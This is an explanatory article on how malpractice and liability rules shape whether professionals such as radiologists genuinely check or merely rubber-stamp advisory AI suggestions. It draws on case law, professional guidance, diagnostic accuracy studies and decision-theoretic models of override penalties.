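# How liability rules affect whether people really check AI suggestions

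## What is a real check of an AI suggestion, and how can liability affect it?

Advisory AI is software that gives a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. Radiologists use it to look for abnormalities on scans, judges see its risk scores for defendants, and some public agencies use it in deciding who gets welfare. Legislators tend to treat the human decision as the safeguard. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. This safeguard only works if the person is willing to disagree with the AI when it is wrong, and rules about who is liable for a mistake can make disagreeing riskier than going along.

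In an emergency department, an AI might flag a head CT scan for a suspected bleed inside the skull, while the radiologist sees no bleed in the images. Someone then has to decide whether to treat the patient, order another scan or send the patient home. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a version of this case that researchers presented to mock jurors. In that version, the AI was right, the radiologist ruled out a bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

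The radiologist here is the user, who makes the decision with the AI's suggestion available. The hospital is the deployer, which puts the AI into use and sets the working conditions, including how many scans the radiologist must get through in a shift. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the system. These three do not hold power in proportion to their responsibility. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that users in many workplaces keep the final responsibility for their decisions but mostly have no say in whether the organisation adopts the system. Employers also tend to expect faster work once the system is in use.

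### Telling a real check from a signature

A real check of an AI suggestion is a review in which the user forms a judgment on the case and would override the AI (decide against its suggestion) if that judgment called for it. This is hard to observe because it depends on what the user would have done if they had disagreed. A radiologist who has agreed with the AI on a thousand scans in a row may have examined all of them or none, and the signature on each report would look the same either way.

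In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use an AI that reads head CTs for bleeding as a worked example of human oversight. They argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to notice a problem and have the control to act on it. They warn that an organisation that assigns responsibility without that control creates an illusion of human control. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That test is sensible for a whole hospital but too coarse for a single user, because harm also falls when the AI improves, even if nobody checks its suggestions.

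Another way to judge whether people check AI suggestions is to count how often they override them, but the count is hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) includes rejection and correction rates among the things to verify, along with the reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend, and warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. A low rate does not necessarily mean poor oversight either, because the AI may be right. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three tools over 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The best tool missed 17 bleeds and wrongly flagged 39 clear scans. A radiologist who caught all 56 mistakes would have overridden it in 1.4% of scans, compared with none for a radiologist who never looked.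 Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, studied 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva, where the tool missed 53 bleeds and wrongly flagged 101 clear scans. A radiologist who caught every mistake there would have overridden the tool in about 7% of scans.

Two other figures are more informative: the share of the AI's errors that the user catches, and the share of the user's overrides that are correct. Neither is much use alone. Someone who overrides only once a year, in the most obvious case, can be right every time they override and still miss nearly every error, while someone who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects every correct suggestion.

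Even an impressive override record has to beat what rejecting every AI suggestion would have scored on the same cases. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covers 61,704 head scans that radiologists read remotely. Only 2.7% of the scans showed bleeds, and only 21.1% of the AI's flags were correct. A reader who dismissed every flag without looking would have caught all the false ones and been right in 79% of overrides, but would also have dismissed every real bleed the AI had found. Time spent is also weak evidence of a real check, although the study does show that checking takes time. Clear scans that the AI had falsely flagged took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read, about a minute longer than clear scans it had not flagged.

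Researchers get closest to the definition when they record what the user thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found 20 that worked this way, with participants deciding, then seeing the AI's advice, then deciding again. How often people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, does not reveal whether they were right to do so. The more informative cases are those in which the first judgment and the advice conflict, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts them as follows:

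- If the user was right and the AI wrong, holding firm is correct self-reliance and giving in is over-reliance. The share of such cases in which the user holds firm is called relative self-reliance.
- If the user was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct AI reliance and refusing is incorrect self-reliance. The share in which the user switches is relative AI reliance.

A user making real checks should score well on both measures, but 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so the measures have had little testing on professionals. Ordinary workflows also often fail to produce the data needed. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed a US practice where radiologists could see the AI's markings while interpreting the scan, so there is no separate record of what they would have concluded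 alone.

The Stockholm figures suggest how much a real check could be worth. The first human readers, mostly residents, found 152 of the 176 bleeds, and the best tool found 159. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that a reader who accepted every correct flag and dismissed every false one would find 169. The study did not test whether actual radiologists would reach that ideal. If the check becomes a formality, the hospital gets the tool's 159 detections along with its 39 false alarms.

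The radiologist in the opening case needs to know who is usually right when the AI flags a bleed and the human sees nothing. The Geneva residents read their scans without seeing the AI's output, and it would have flagged 6 of the 12 bleeds they missed. But it also raised roughly 100 false flags, so a resident who had seen no bleed and stuck to that reading would have been right in about 94% of such disagreements. In Stockholm, the best tool flagged 17 bleeds that the first reader had missed, so the first reader would have been right at most 70% of the time. Sticking to one's own reading is usually correct in both hospitals, but in Stockholm it is wrong often enough that nobody should do it without a second look.

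### Misplaced trust and fear of blame

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output and overlook information that contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, where the user acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same error.

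Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, a radiologist glances at the highlighted patch and signs without studying the rest of the scan. In the strong form, the radiologist studies the scan, sees nothing there, and concludes that the AI must know better. They exclude some errors from the concept, such as those caused by an unreasonable workload. If a hospital allows only 30 seconds per scan, it has a staffing problem, and blaming the resulting errors on its radiologists' psychology would be misleading.

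People can also be too reluctant to rely on AI suggestions. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a preference for human judgment even where algorithms generally perform better, and attributes it partly to people forgiving human errors more readily than algorithmic ones. The preference is not a mistake where humans perform better. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Such distrust would be sensible with a tool whose flags are wrong four times in five, even though it might look like prejudice.

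Default bias is the tendency to keep the option already proposed because departing from it is, or feels, worse for the person deciding. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe a judge reluctant to overrule a high-risk score and a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure. In their account, a recommendation can change what the user wants to do without changing what the user believes about the case.

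Automation bias is a mistake about the AI, which *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* models as an overestimate of the algorithm's accuracy. Following a suggestion out of fear of blame need not involve any mistake. The radiologist may know exactly how unreliable the flag is and believe the scan is clear, yet still treat it as a possible bleed because an error made against the AI's advice would be harder to defend. From the outside, this looks identical to strong automation bias, since in both cases someone sees the contrary evidence and follows the AI anyway. Showing the radiologist the tool's true error rate may cure overtrust, but it won't help a radiologist who already knows the error rate and is worried about a lawsuit.

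The survey suggests that such people exist. Of the 65 radiologists, 21 said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode an AI recommendation. Only two said they would trust the AI over their own reading when the two conflicted, so at least 19 felt vulnerable about overriding a tool that they did not say they would trust in a conflict. The questionnaire recorded how radiologists felt, but it did not directly measure how they read scans.

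A cautious response to a doubtful flag is not always defensive. If the chance of a brain bleed is 6%, the patient may need another scan. Fear of blame does harm when it leads the user to order more tests than the patient's own interest would justify, and the patient then bears the anxiety and discomfort of those extra tests.

### Who can be liable in each of the four outcomes

Negligence is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful person in the same position, here a competent radiologist. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a malpractice claim in both the United States and Germany requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and an injury caused by the breach. The patient generally carries the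 burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence leaves any of these points open.

Under strict liability, the liable party pays for harm even if nobody was careless. Product liability makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products. It is often strict, but the injured person still has to show a defect. Enterprise liability falls on the organisation that runs the activity instead of the individual user. In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, Mayrhofer (2025) considers it for decisions that people make with AI.

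With the flagged CT scan there are four ways things can turn out.

| | AI right: there is a bleed | AI wrong: there is no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| User follows | The patient gets treatment. The decision does no harm, so there is normally no claim. | The patient gets needless tests or treatment. The user may be negligent if a careful radiologist would have dismissed the flag. The deployer may answer for its staff or its working conditions, and the developer for a defective product. |
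| User overrides | The bleed goes untreated. The user is the most exposed, with the AI's flag as evidence. The deployer may answer too. The developer is hard to reach, because its product gave the right answer. | The patient avoids needless care. The decision does no harm, so there is normally no claim. |

A fair measure of the penalty for overriding an AI compares cases with the same error. The two harmful outcomes in the table involve different errors, and a missed bleed is usually far worse than an unnecessary scan, so any difference in blame may simply reflect the difference in harm. Suppose instead that two radiologists miss the same bleed in the same kind of patient, one after the AI flagged it and the other after the AI also found nothing. The deviation penalty is the extra blame, liability or trouble that the first radiologist faces. Tacconelli and colleagues also hold harm constant.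 In every version of their cancer case the patient comes to harm, and only the AI's advice and the doctor's response to it vary.

In the article from Penn State, Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, describes the deviation penalty this way, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." In earlier work by the same research group, mock jurors were also less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Baird's colleague Michael Bernstein says in Medicine@Brown (2025), the magazine of the university's medical school, that missing an abnormality the AI found could be legally worse than missing it with no AI at all. Bernstein is comparing having the AI with not having it, while the deviation penalty depends on how the user responds to the AI's suggestion.

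Employers and disciplinary committees, as well as courts, can penalize overrides, for example by requiring a written explanation for every override but none for agreement, or by asking only why somebody ignored the machine. Good overrides do little to offset the penalty, whatever its source. When a radiologist correctly rejects a false flag, no claim follows. Lawsuits arise from the overrides that went wrong, even if these are as rare as in Geneva, where they would have been about six in a hundred.

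Liability can therefore affect a check at two points. It can change what radiologists report after they have looked at the images and disagreed with the AI's flag. It can also affect whether they look carefully in the first place, because a radiologist who expects to follow the flag whatever the images show gains little from an extra minute of looking. Formal models of liability make this incentive precise.

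## What does the law say now when a professional follows or rejects an AI suggestion?

If a radiologist overrode an AI and was sued, courts would mostly apply rules that predate the software. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that England and Wales have no liability regime specific to AI. In the United States, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI. In both places, a lawsuit depends on whether the professional took reasonable care, and agreeing or disagreeing with the AI matters only as evidence of whether they did.

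The main recent account of the English position is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led legal group, published the final version in July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, but Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports the UKJT's point that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

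### The four outcomes in a negligence claim

Duty is usually easier for a patient to prove than breach or causation. A&O Shearman cite the UKJT's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether they read the scan with AI or with the naked eye.

When the radiologist follows a correct flag or rejects a false one, there is normally no claim, even if they never looked at the images. Negligence law doesn't penalize skipping a check when things happen to end well, or reward checking carefully.

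If the radiologist follows a false flag and the patient undergoes needless treatment, the dispute is about breach of duty. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor who relies on a tool recommended by NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS, starts out within the bounds of reasonable practice. Blind reliance on an output that contradicts the clinical signs may still be negligent. Berz applies the same reasoning to a doctor who stops investigating because the tool failed to flag a brain tumour. If the reliance was reasonable, the claim against the doctor fails and the patient has to consider suing the tool's developer or supplier, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

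If the radiologist rejects a correct flag and the bleed goes untreated, the court has to decide whether a reasonably careful radiologist could have dismissed the flag. Negligence law weighs the chance of harm together with its gravity and the burden of avoiding it, so the radiologist cannot rely only on being usually right, as the Geneva residents would have been in about 94% of such disagreements. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if they omit a precaution for which B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

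Suppose a missed bleed is as bad for the patient as 1,000 unnecessary repeat scans. A 6% chance of a bleed then carries an expected harm equal to 60 repeat scans, while settling the matter takes only one. English courts do not use the formula, but Berz notes that they weigh the same factors without numbers, and cites a 1999 case in which even a small likelihood of serious harm made a failure to refer the patient logically indefensible. On this reasoning, the careful response to a doubtful flag is often to look again before accepting or rejecting it.

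The patient must also prove causation, which means showing on the balance of probabilities that careful treatment would have avoided the harm. If earlier surgery would not have prevented the brain damage, the claim fails, however careless the doctor was to override the AI. Clyde & Co expect causation to be difficult to prove when nobody can reconstruct what the AI would have produced if the doctor had used it properly. That difficulty largely disappears when the doctor overrode a correct suggestion, because the patient's lawyer can point to the AI's output. A patient harmed by a false flag must instead prove that a careful radiologist would have spotted the AI's mistake.

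### How an AI suggestion becomes evidence

English courts take the standard of care in medicine from two cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. An AI suggestion cannot set the standard by itself, because it is a prediction about one patient, not a body of medical opinion. According to Clyde & Co, the UKJT expects courts to rely on expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done in that task and situation, and to take any existing guidelines into account.

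An AI's accuracy is also not enough to decide whether a doctor should have followed its suggestion. A tool that is more accurate than the average radiologist may not be more accurate than the one being sued, and it may do badly on patients unlike those in its training data. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations.

A suggestion can still count as evidence of what a careful doctor would have done, and the closest model is how courts treat clinical guidelines. Following NICE guidance is ordinarily strong evidence of reasonable practice, while a doctor who departs from established protocols needs to explain why. Berz expects AI suggestions to gain weight in a similar way. The doctor keeps wide discretion when the tool is new and no professional body has endorsed it. Once a body such as NICE endorses the tool for a particular use, a doctor who rejects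 its output should be ready to give a clinical reason. If relying on the tool then becomes ordinary practice, following its suggestion is evidence of competence, and a doctor who overrides it has to justify that by pointing to something about the patient or a known limitation of the tool.

Berz adds the condition that the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why the tool made its recommendation, for example from a map of the image regions that influenced it. This is a sensible limit on any duty to follow a recommendation, but it is Berz's proposal and not an established rule. *Bolam* would not obviously stop a patient's expert from arguing that an unexplained flag was a warning that deserved a second look.

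So the legal doctrine itself modestly penalizes professionals for departing from an AI suggestion, and the penalty grows as the tool becomes routine. A radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI also missed can cite the AI's agreement as some evidence of care, but one who dismissed a correct flag has to explain the disagreement.

A good explanation should be enough, and it can be statistical. Berz works through the example of a breast-cancer test for women of whom 1% have the disease. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer is

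(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 9%.

Knowing this gives a doctor an excellent reason not to start treatment based on the flag alone, but a poor reason to refuse to investigate further. Vague distrust would be a weaker reason to reject the flag. According to Berz, unease alone does not excuse doctors who decline to use an endorsed tool at all, but evidence that the tool is biased or unsuited to their patients might.

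The explanation also has to be available at trial. English judges sometimes draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In a case about workplace noise, the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had skipped mandatory noise assessments. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but a radiologist's reasons for disagreeing with the AI are preserved only if the radiologist writes them down. Otherwise, the file may contain little more than the AI's warning and the radiologist's decision to override it.

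Leaving the tool switched off may not protect a professional from liability. The UKJT's statement gives the example of a radiologist who could be criticised for not using an AI that is effective at finding cancerous tumours. Chau, Spuur and colleagues (2026), in *Malpractice in the machine age*, likewise see potential for claims both when clinicians fail to use validated systems and when they rely on poorly tested ones. A duty to use a tool does not require professionals to follow its suggestions, but it makes recorded disagreements with the tool harder to avoid.

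### The 2019 worry about following AI

A few years ago, following the AI looked like the risky choice. Writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019, Price, Gerke and Cohen expected a doctor who accepted unusual AI advice to face more liability if it went wrong, because malpractice law favours standard care. The safe course was to give the standard treatment whatever the AI recommended. Their example was a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI to help set chemotherapy doses. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer later built an experiment on it in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In the experiment, the standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks, and in some versions the AI recommends 4,500 mg.

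On that view, the law would discourage doctors from using AI for what makes it valuable, spotting patients who need something other than standard care. A doctor who rejected an AI's advice to give the standard dose could also be liable, but for departing from standard care rather than for ignoring the AI.

A rule that favours customary treatment gives little protection to a radiologist who rejects an AI's flag on a head CT. Standard care in this case means reading the scan competently, so there is no standard answer to follow when the radiologist and the AI disagree about what the image shows.

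Some American jurisdictions have moved from asking what doctors customarily do to asking what a reasonable physician would do, so AI advice can more easily count in favour of an unusual treatment. Tobia and colleagues, and later Tacconelli and colleagues, put the chemotherapy case to members of the public, who did not blame the doctor more for following the non-standard advice than for rejecting it. These findings weaken the 2019 prediction because American juries decide what counts as reasonable, although reactions to a short written scenario do not change legal doctrine. Tobia and colleagues also expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to strengthen as the tools become common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what they think is usual.

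Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, on the "bind" clinicians are in. They may be accused of negligence if they reject an appropriate AI output, and they may become the obvious target for damages if they follow a bad one.

### What the Alabama court decided in *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The best-known American judgment in this area is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville to find out whether he had inherited his father's fatal heart defect. The clinic ran several tests and sent the data to HeartWise, a company in Texas, whose staff entered it into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal. The software applied screening protocols from a university heart centre, so it was probably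 much simpler than an AI that reads scans.

The report put Sampson's heart-ultrasound measurements in the normal range. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner gave Sampson what his mother described as a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition. The doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson's death.

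His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. Her negligence claim against HeartWise failed. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols, but she had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme designed for people in their fifties. She alleged bad interpretation, diagnosis and referral, but the court found that these tasks "clearly belonged" to the doctors. The licensing agreement supported this finding, since it left the clinic with final authority over patient care.

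*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the developer's escape from liability to that agreement. But the agreement was only one of several reasons, and the developer did not escape entirely, because the court also revived a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising. A developer therefore can't count on a contract clause to protect it if its software gives wrong answers, a situation the court did not have to rule on.

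In *Sampson*, the Supreme Court assigned the final decision to the doctors but did not decide whether they were negligent. The trial judge had dismissed the negligence claims against the doctors even though they had never asked for that, so the Supreme Court sent those claims back. *Sampson* also involved doctors who accepted a reassuring result, so it does not directly address what happens to a doctor who overrides a warning.

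The UKJT's approach to developers may be somewhat more demanding. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the UKJT's statement suggests that the developer of a scan-reading application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. That difficulty would also help the radiologist, because it is harder to call someone careless for missing an error that is hard to see.

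4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that few cases have reached the courts, and Phillips finds no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI. Berz therefore reasons from older disputes about guidelines and missing records. With so little precedent, any claim about how a court would treat a professional who overrides an AI suggestion is a prediction.

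### Judges, juries and experts

Those predictions also depend on who has to be persuaded. In the United States, lay jurors typically decide after hearing experts hired by each side. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the likely verdict shapes the settlement. A radiologist who rejected an AI flag because such flags are usually false would have to explain that to jurors with no medical training, while the other side's expert showed them the flag.

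German judges take a more active part in weighing the evidence and routinely appoint an independent medical expert. Tacconelli and colleagues say this expert's opinion is often decisive, and that experts hired by the parties carry less weight. In practice the radiologist has to satisfy another doctor, which should make false-alarm rates easier to explain. But that doctor may also disapprove of colleagues who ignore a tool that everyone else uses.

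In England a judge hears the experts and decides without a jury. On paper, the *Bolam* test gives radiologists the most room to override an AI flag, because it is enough that a responsible body of colleagues would have dismissed the flag for logical reasons, even if most would not have. The same test protects a radiologist who followed the flag, so it favours neither choice until opinion among radiologists does. An NHS patient can also sue the hospital trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence and owes the patient a duty of its own.

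The English approach also applies to lawyers. Legal Cheek reports that, for solicitors and barristers, the UKJT asks whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used AI in the same situation. A lawyer can be negligent for not using AI, and also for failing to check its output for errors and biases. If an AI flags a risky clause in a contract and the solicitor decides it is harmless, the same test would presumably protect the solicitor if a reasonable colleague could have reached that view after reading the clause, but not if the solicitor had dismissed the warning without considering it.

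### What professional bodies ask for

Courts consider professional guidance when they decide what reasonable care requires, and regulators can discipline people without a lawsuit. The most explicit American guidance on disagreement with AI is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a report by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license and discipline doctors. The report is not binding, but JD Supra advises healthcare providers to take note of it because those boards have authority over physicians who use AI.

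The FSMB asks physicians for reasons whether they follow or reject an AI's treatment recommendation. A physician who follows one should be prepared to provide a rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. This goes further than negligence law, which imposes no liability when a physician agrees without thinking but causes no injury. The guidance may have little effect in such cases, though, because a good outcome gives nobody much reason to complain.

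The FSMB expects more of a physician who overrides the AI, who should document the rationale and be prepared to defend the decision if the outcome is poor. It also says that physicians should generally disagree with the AI only because following it would not uphold the standard of care. Read strictly, this is tougher than ordinary negligence law. If two treatments are both acceptable, *Bolam* lets the doctor choose either, but under the FSMB's wording, a doctor who prefers the second has no obvious ground for departing from an AI that recommended the first.

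The guidance does contain a more even-handed requirement that the record show how the physician used a tool's result, whether they followed or rejected it. But a brief note that the physician considered the result might be enough, and it would reveal little about whether they examined the case.

Other advice treats agreement and disagreement more equally. Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians who consult chatbots record the prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Berz wants records of how a doctor came to accept, modify or set aside an AI's output. Either approach would take more of a doctor's time than the FSMB's, because doctors usually agree with the AI. Under the FSMB's text, a radiologist who agrees with the flag can sign the report and give a full reason later if anyone asks, while one who disagrees has to write out the reason before opening the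 next scan.

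## Why does a heavier penalty for overriding lead people to follow without checking?

McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 model shows how a penalty for overriding the AI makes users want stronger evidence before they do so. In the model, the user already has all the information they will get, so the penalty's effect on checking effort needs a separate calculation.

### How the penalty changes the decision

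The user in the model chooses between a safe action and a risky one without knowing whether the outcome will be good or bad. For a judge, the safe action is to jail a defendant before trial and the risky one is to release them. Jailing someone who would not have committed a crime is an error with a loss of c_I, and releasing someone who then commits one is an error with a loss of c_II.

If the judge puts the chance of a crime at p, jailing the defendant costs (1 − p) × c_I on average and releasing them costs p × c_II. Release is the better choice when

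p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II).

Suppose the judge considers a crime by a released defendant four times as bad as a needless detention, so c_I = 1 and c_II = 4. The threshold is then 1/5, and the judge releases anyone whose chance of committing a crime is 20% or less.

Now suppose an algorithm recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and a crime follows, the judge expects extra trouble worth Δ_II, perhaps because newspapers will report that the judge ignored a warning. The average cost of release rises to p × (c_II + Δ_II), and the judge releases the defendant only when

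p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

With Δ_II = 5, the threshold drops to 1/10. A defendant with a 15% chance of committing a crime would have gone free without the penalty but now goes to jail, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant is the same. Anything the judge learned about the defendant from the algorithm is already included in p.

A penalty can also apply in the other direction, when the algorithm recommends release and the judge is penalized an extra Δ_I for a needless detention. The threshold for detention then rises to (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I), and the judge releases more people. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in practice because overcautious errors are hard to see. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done outside, or how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an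 insurer but is unlikely to be sued for it. People therefore find it harder to override an AI's warning than its reassurance.

How much a penalty distorts decisions depends on how much worse one error is than the other. In the earlier head-scan example, a missed bleed was as bad as 1,000 unnecessary repeat scans, so the radiologist orders another scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 1,001. A penalty that makes a miss count twice as much lowers that threshold to 1 in 2,001. A patient with a 6% chance of a bleed gets the scan either way, and the penalty changes the decision only for patients whose risk is already tiny. The judge's two possible errors are much closer in seriousness, so the penalty affects a far wider range of cases.

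Part of the penalty may come from loss aversion rather than law, in which case that part would remain even if overrides carried no legal liability. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this alone produces their model if users treat the recommendation as the baseline. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains behaves as if Δ_II were equal to c_II.

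An employer can also make every override burdensome, even a correct one. The Federation of State Medical Boards, for instance, tells physicians to document their reasons when they disagree with an AI. If each override of a warning places a burden d on the user, the threshold becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II), which is zero when d equals c_I. So a radiologist who minds the paperwork more than a needless scan will order the scan even when certain that the patient has no bleed. A penalty for errors alone never has this effect, because someone certain of being right has no reason to fear it.

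### Fewer bad overrides, more errors

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that users follow a recommendation at least as often when the penalty for erring against it goes up (Proposition 1). They also prove that as the penalties grow without limit, errors made against the recommendation disappear, because users override only when they are sure.

Proposition 2 is that decisions get worse, or at best stay the same, as the penalty grows. Decisions are worse if errors do more harm to the organisation on average, not counting the penalty itself. Without a penalty, users would weigh their own evidence correctly, so any change of threshold discards some of that evidence. The result assumes that the user and the organisation agree about how bad each error is. If the user cares too little about missed bleeds, a penalty may correct this, which is one reason to think some penalties are justified.

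Their worked example shows how these results can be true at the same time. The user sees a number H, and the AI sees a number M. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad when H + M is at least 1. Both errors carry a loss of 1, so without a penalty the user takes the risky action when the chance of a bad outcome is 50% or less.

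The user working alone takes the risky action when H is at most 1/2 and errs in 25% of cases. The AI working alone would apply the same rule to M and also err in 25% of cases. When they work together, the AI recommends the safe action if M is above 1/2 and the risky action otherwise. The user sees this recommendation but not M.

After a safe recommendation, the user knows that M lies between 1/2 and 1, so for any H up to 1/2, the chance of a bad outcome is 2H. The user overrides when that chance is at most 1/2, which means H is at most 1/4. After a safe recommendation, the user therefore overrides 25% of the time, and the pair errs 12.5% of the time. The same rates hold after a risky recommendation, so working together halves the error rate.

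Adding a penalty of Δ_II = 2 for errors made by overriding a safe recommendation lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4, and the user then overrides only when H is at most 1/8. The table covers the cases where the AI recommends the safe action.

| Penalty | Overrides | Errors made by overriding | Errors made by following | All errors | Share of the AI's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 75% |
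| Δ_II = 2 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The penalty cuts mistaken overrides by three quarters and raises the share of overrides that are correct from 75% to 87.5%. An organisation that looked only at its overrides would conclude that its staff had become more careful. But the penalty prevents 12.5 overrides for every 100 safe recommendations, and about 8 of those overrides would have been right. Under the penalty, the user catches fewer than half of the AI's errors.

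With an unlimited penalty, the user follows every safe recommendation and the error rate rises to the AI's own 25%. The rate cannot go higher in this model, because under a heavy penalty the user makes only the few overrides with the strongest evidence behind them.

If the user is better than the AI, though, the pair can do worse than the user would alone (Proposition 2, second part). For example, a radiologist might err in 5% of cases when reading alone, and the AI in 20%. If heavy penalties stop the radiologist from ever overriding, installing the AI quadruples the error rate. Without a penalty, a user who understood the recommendation correctly could never lose by receiving it, because they could ignore it.

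### When checking stops being worth the effort

The user in the example learns H for free. A radiologist has to study the images, which takes time away from other patients. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a user who can either accept the AI's suggestion or work out the answer alone. A correct decision earns the user γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. The user accepts the suggestion when

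P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the user are right. If the effort is worth 2 and the gap between a right and a wrong decision is worth 100, the user accepts the suggestion even when the AI is up to two percentage points less accurate. This user knows both accuracy rates and has no bias towards the machine. The effort is simply worth more to them than the small improvement.

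A heavier penalty for overriding the AI makes checking even less rewarding. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a wrong decision does 100 units of harm. A check takes effort equivalent to 2 units of harm to the user. It catches 80% of the AI's errors and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where the AI was right. The user bears a share *a* of the harm after wrongly following the AI, and a share *b* after wrongly overriding it. These shares include legal liability and anything else that makes the user care about the result, such as conscience or reputation. They can be greater than 1 if a lawsuit would hurt the user more than the error hurt the patient.

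Following without a check costs the user 10a per case on average. If the user checks and acts on the result, 2% of cases end in an AI error that the check missed, and 4.5% end in a mistaken override. The cost is therefore 2 + 2a + 4.5b, and checking pays when

8a > 4.5b + 2.

| Who bears what | Cost of following unchecked | Cost of checking and acting on it | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
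| Full harm either way (a = 1, b = 1) | 10 | 8.5 | Checks |
| Half the harm after following (a = 0.5, b = 1) | 5 | 7.5 | Follows unchecked |
| Double the harm after overriding (a = 1, b = 2) | 10 | 13 | Follows unchecked |
| No share of the harm (a = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 2 | Follows unchecked |

Checking would be worthwhile for the patients in all four rows because it lowers the rate of wrong decisions from 10% to 6.5%, saving harm worth 3.5 per case for effort worth 2. But only the user in the top row has a reason to check.

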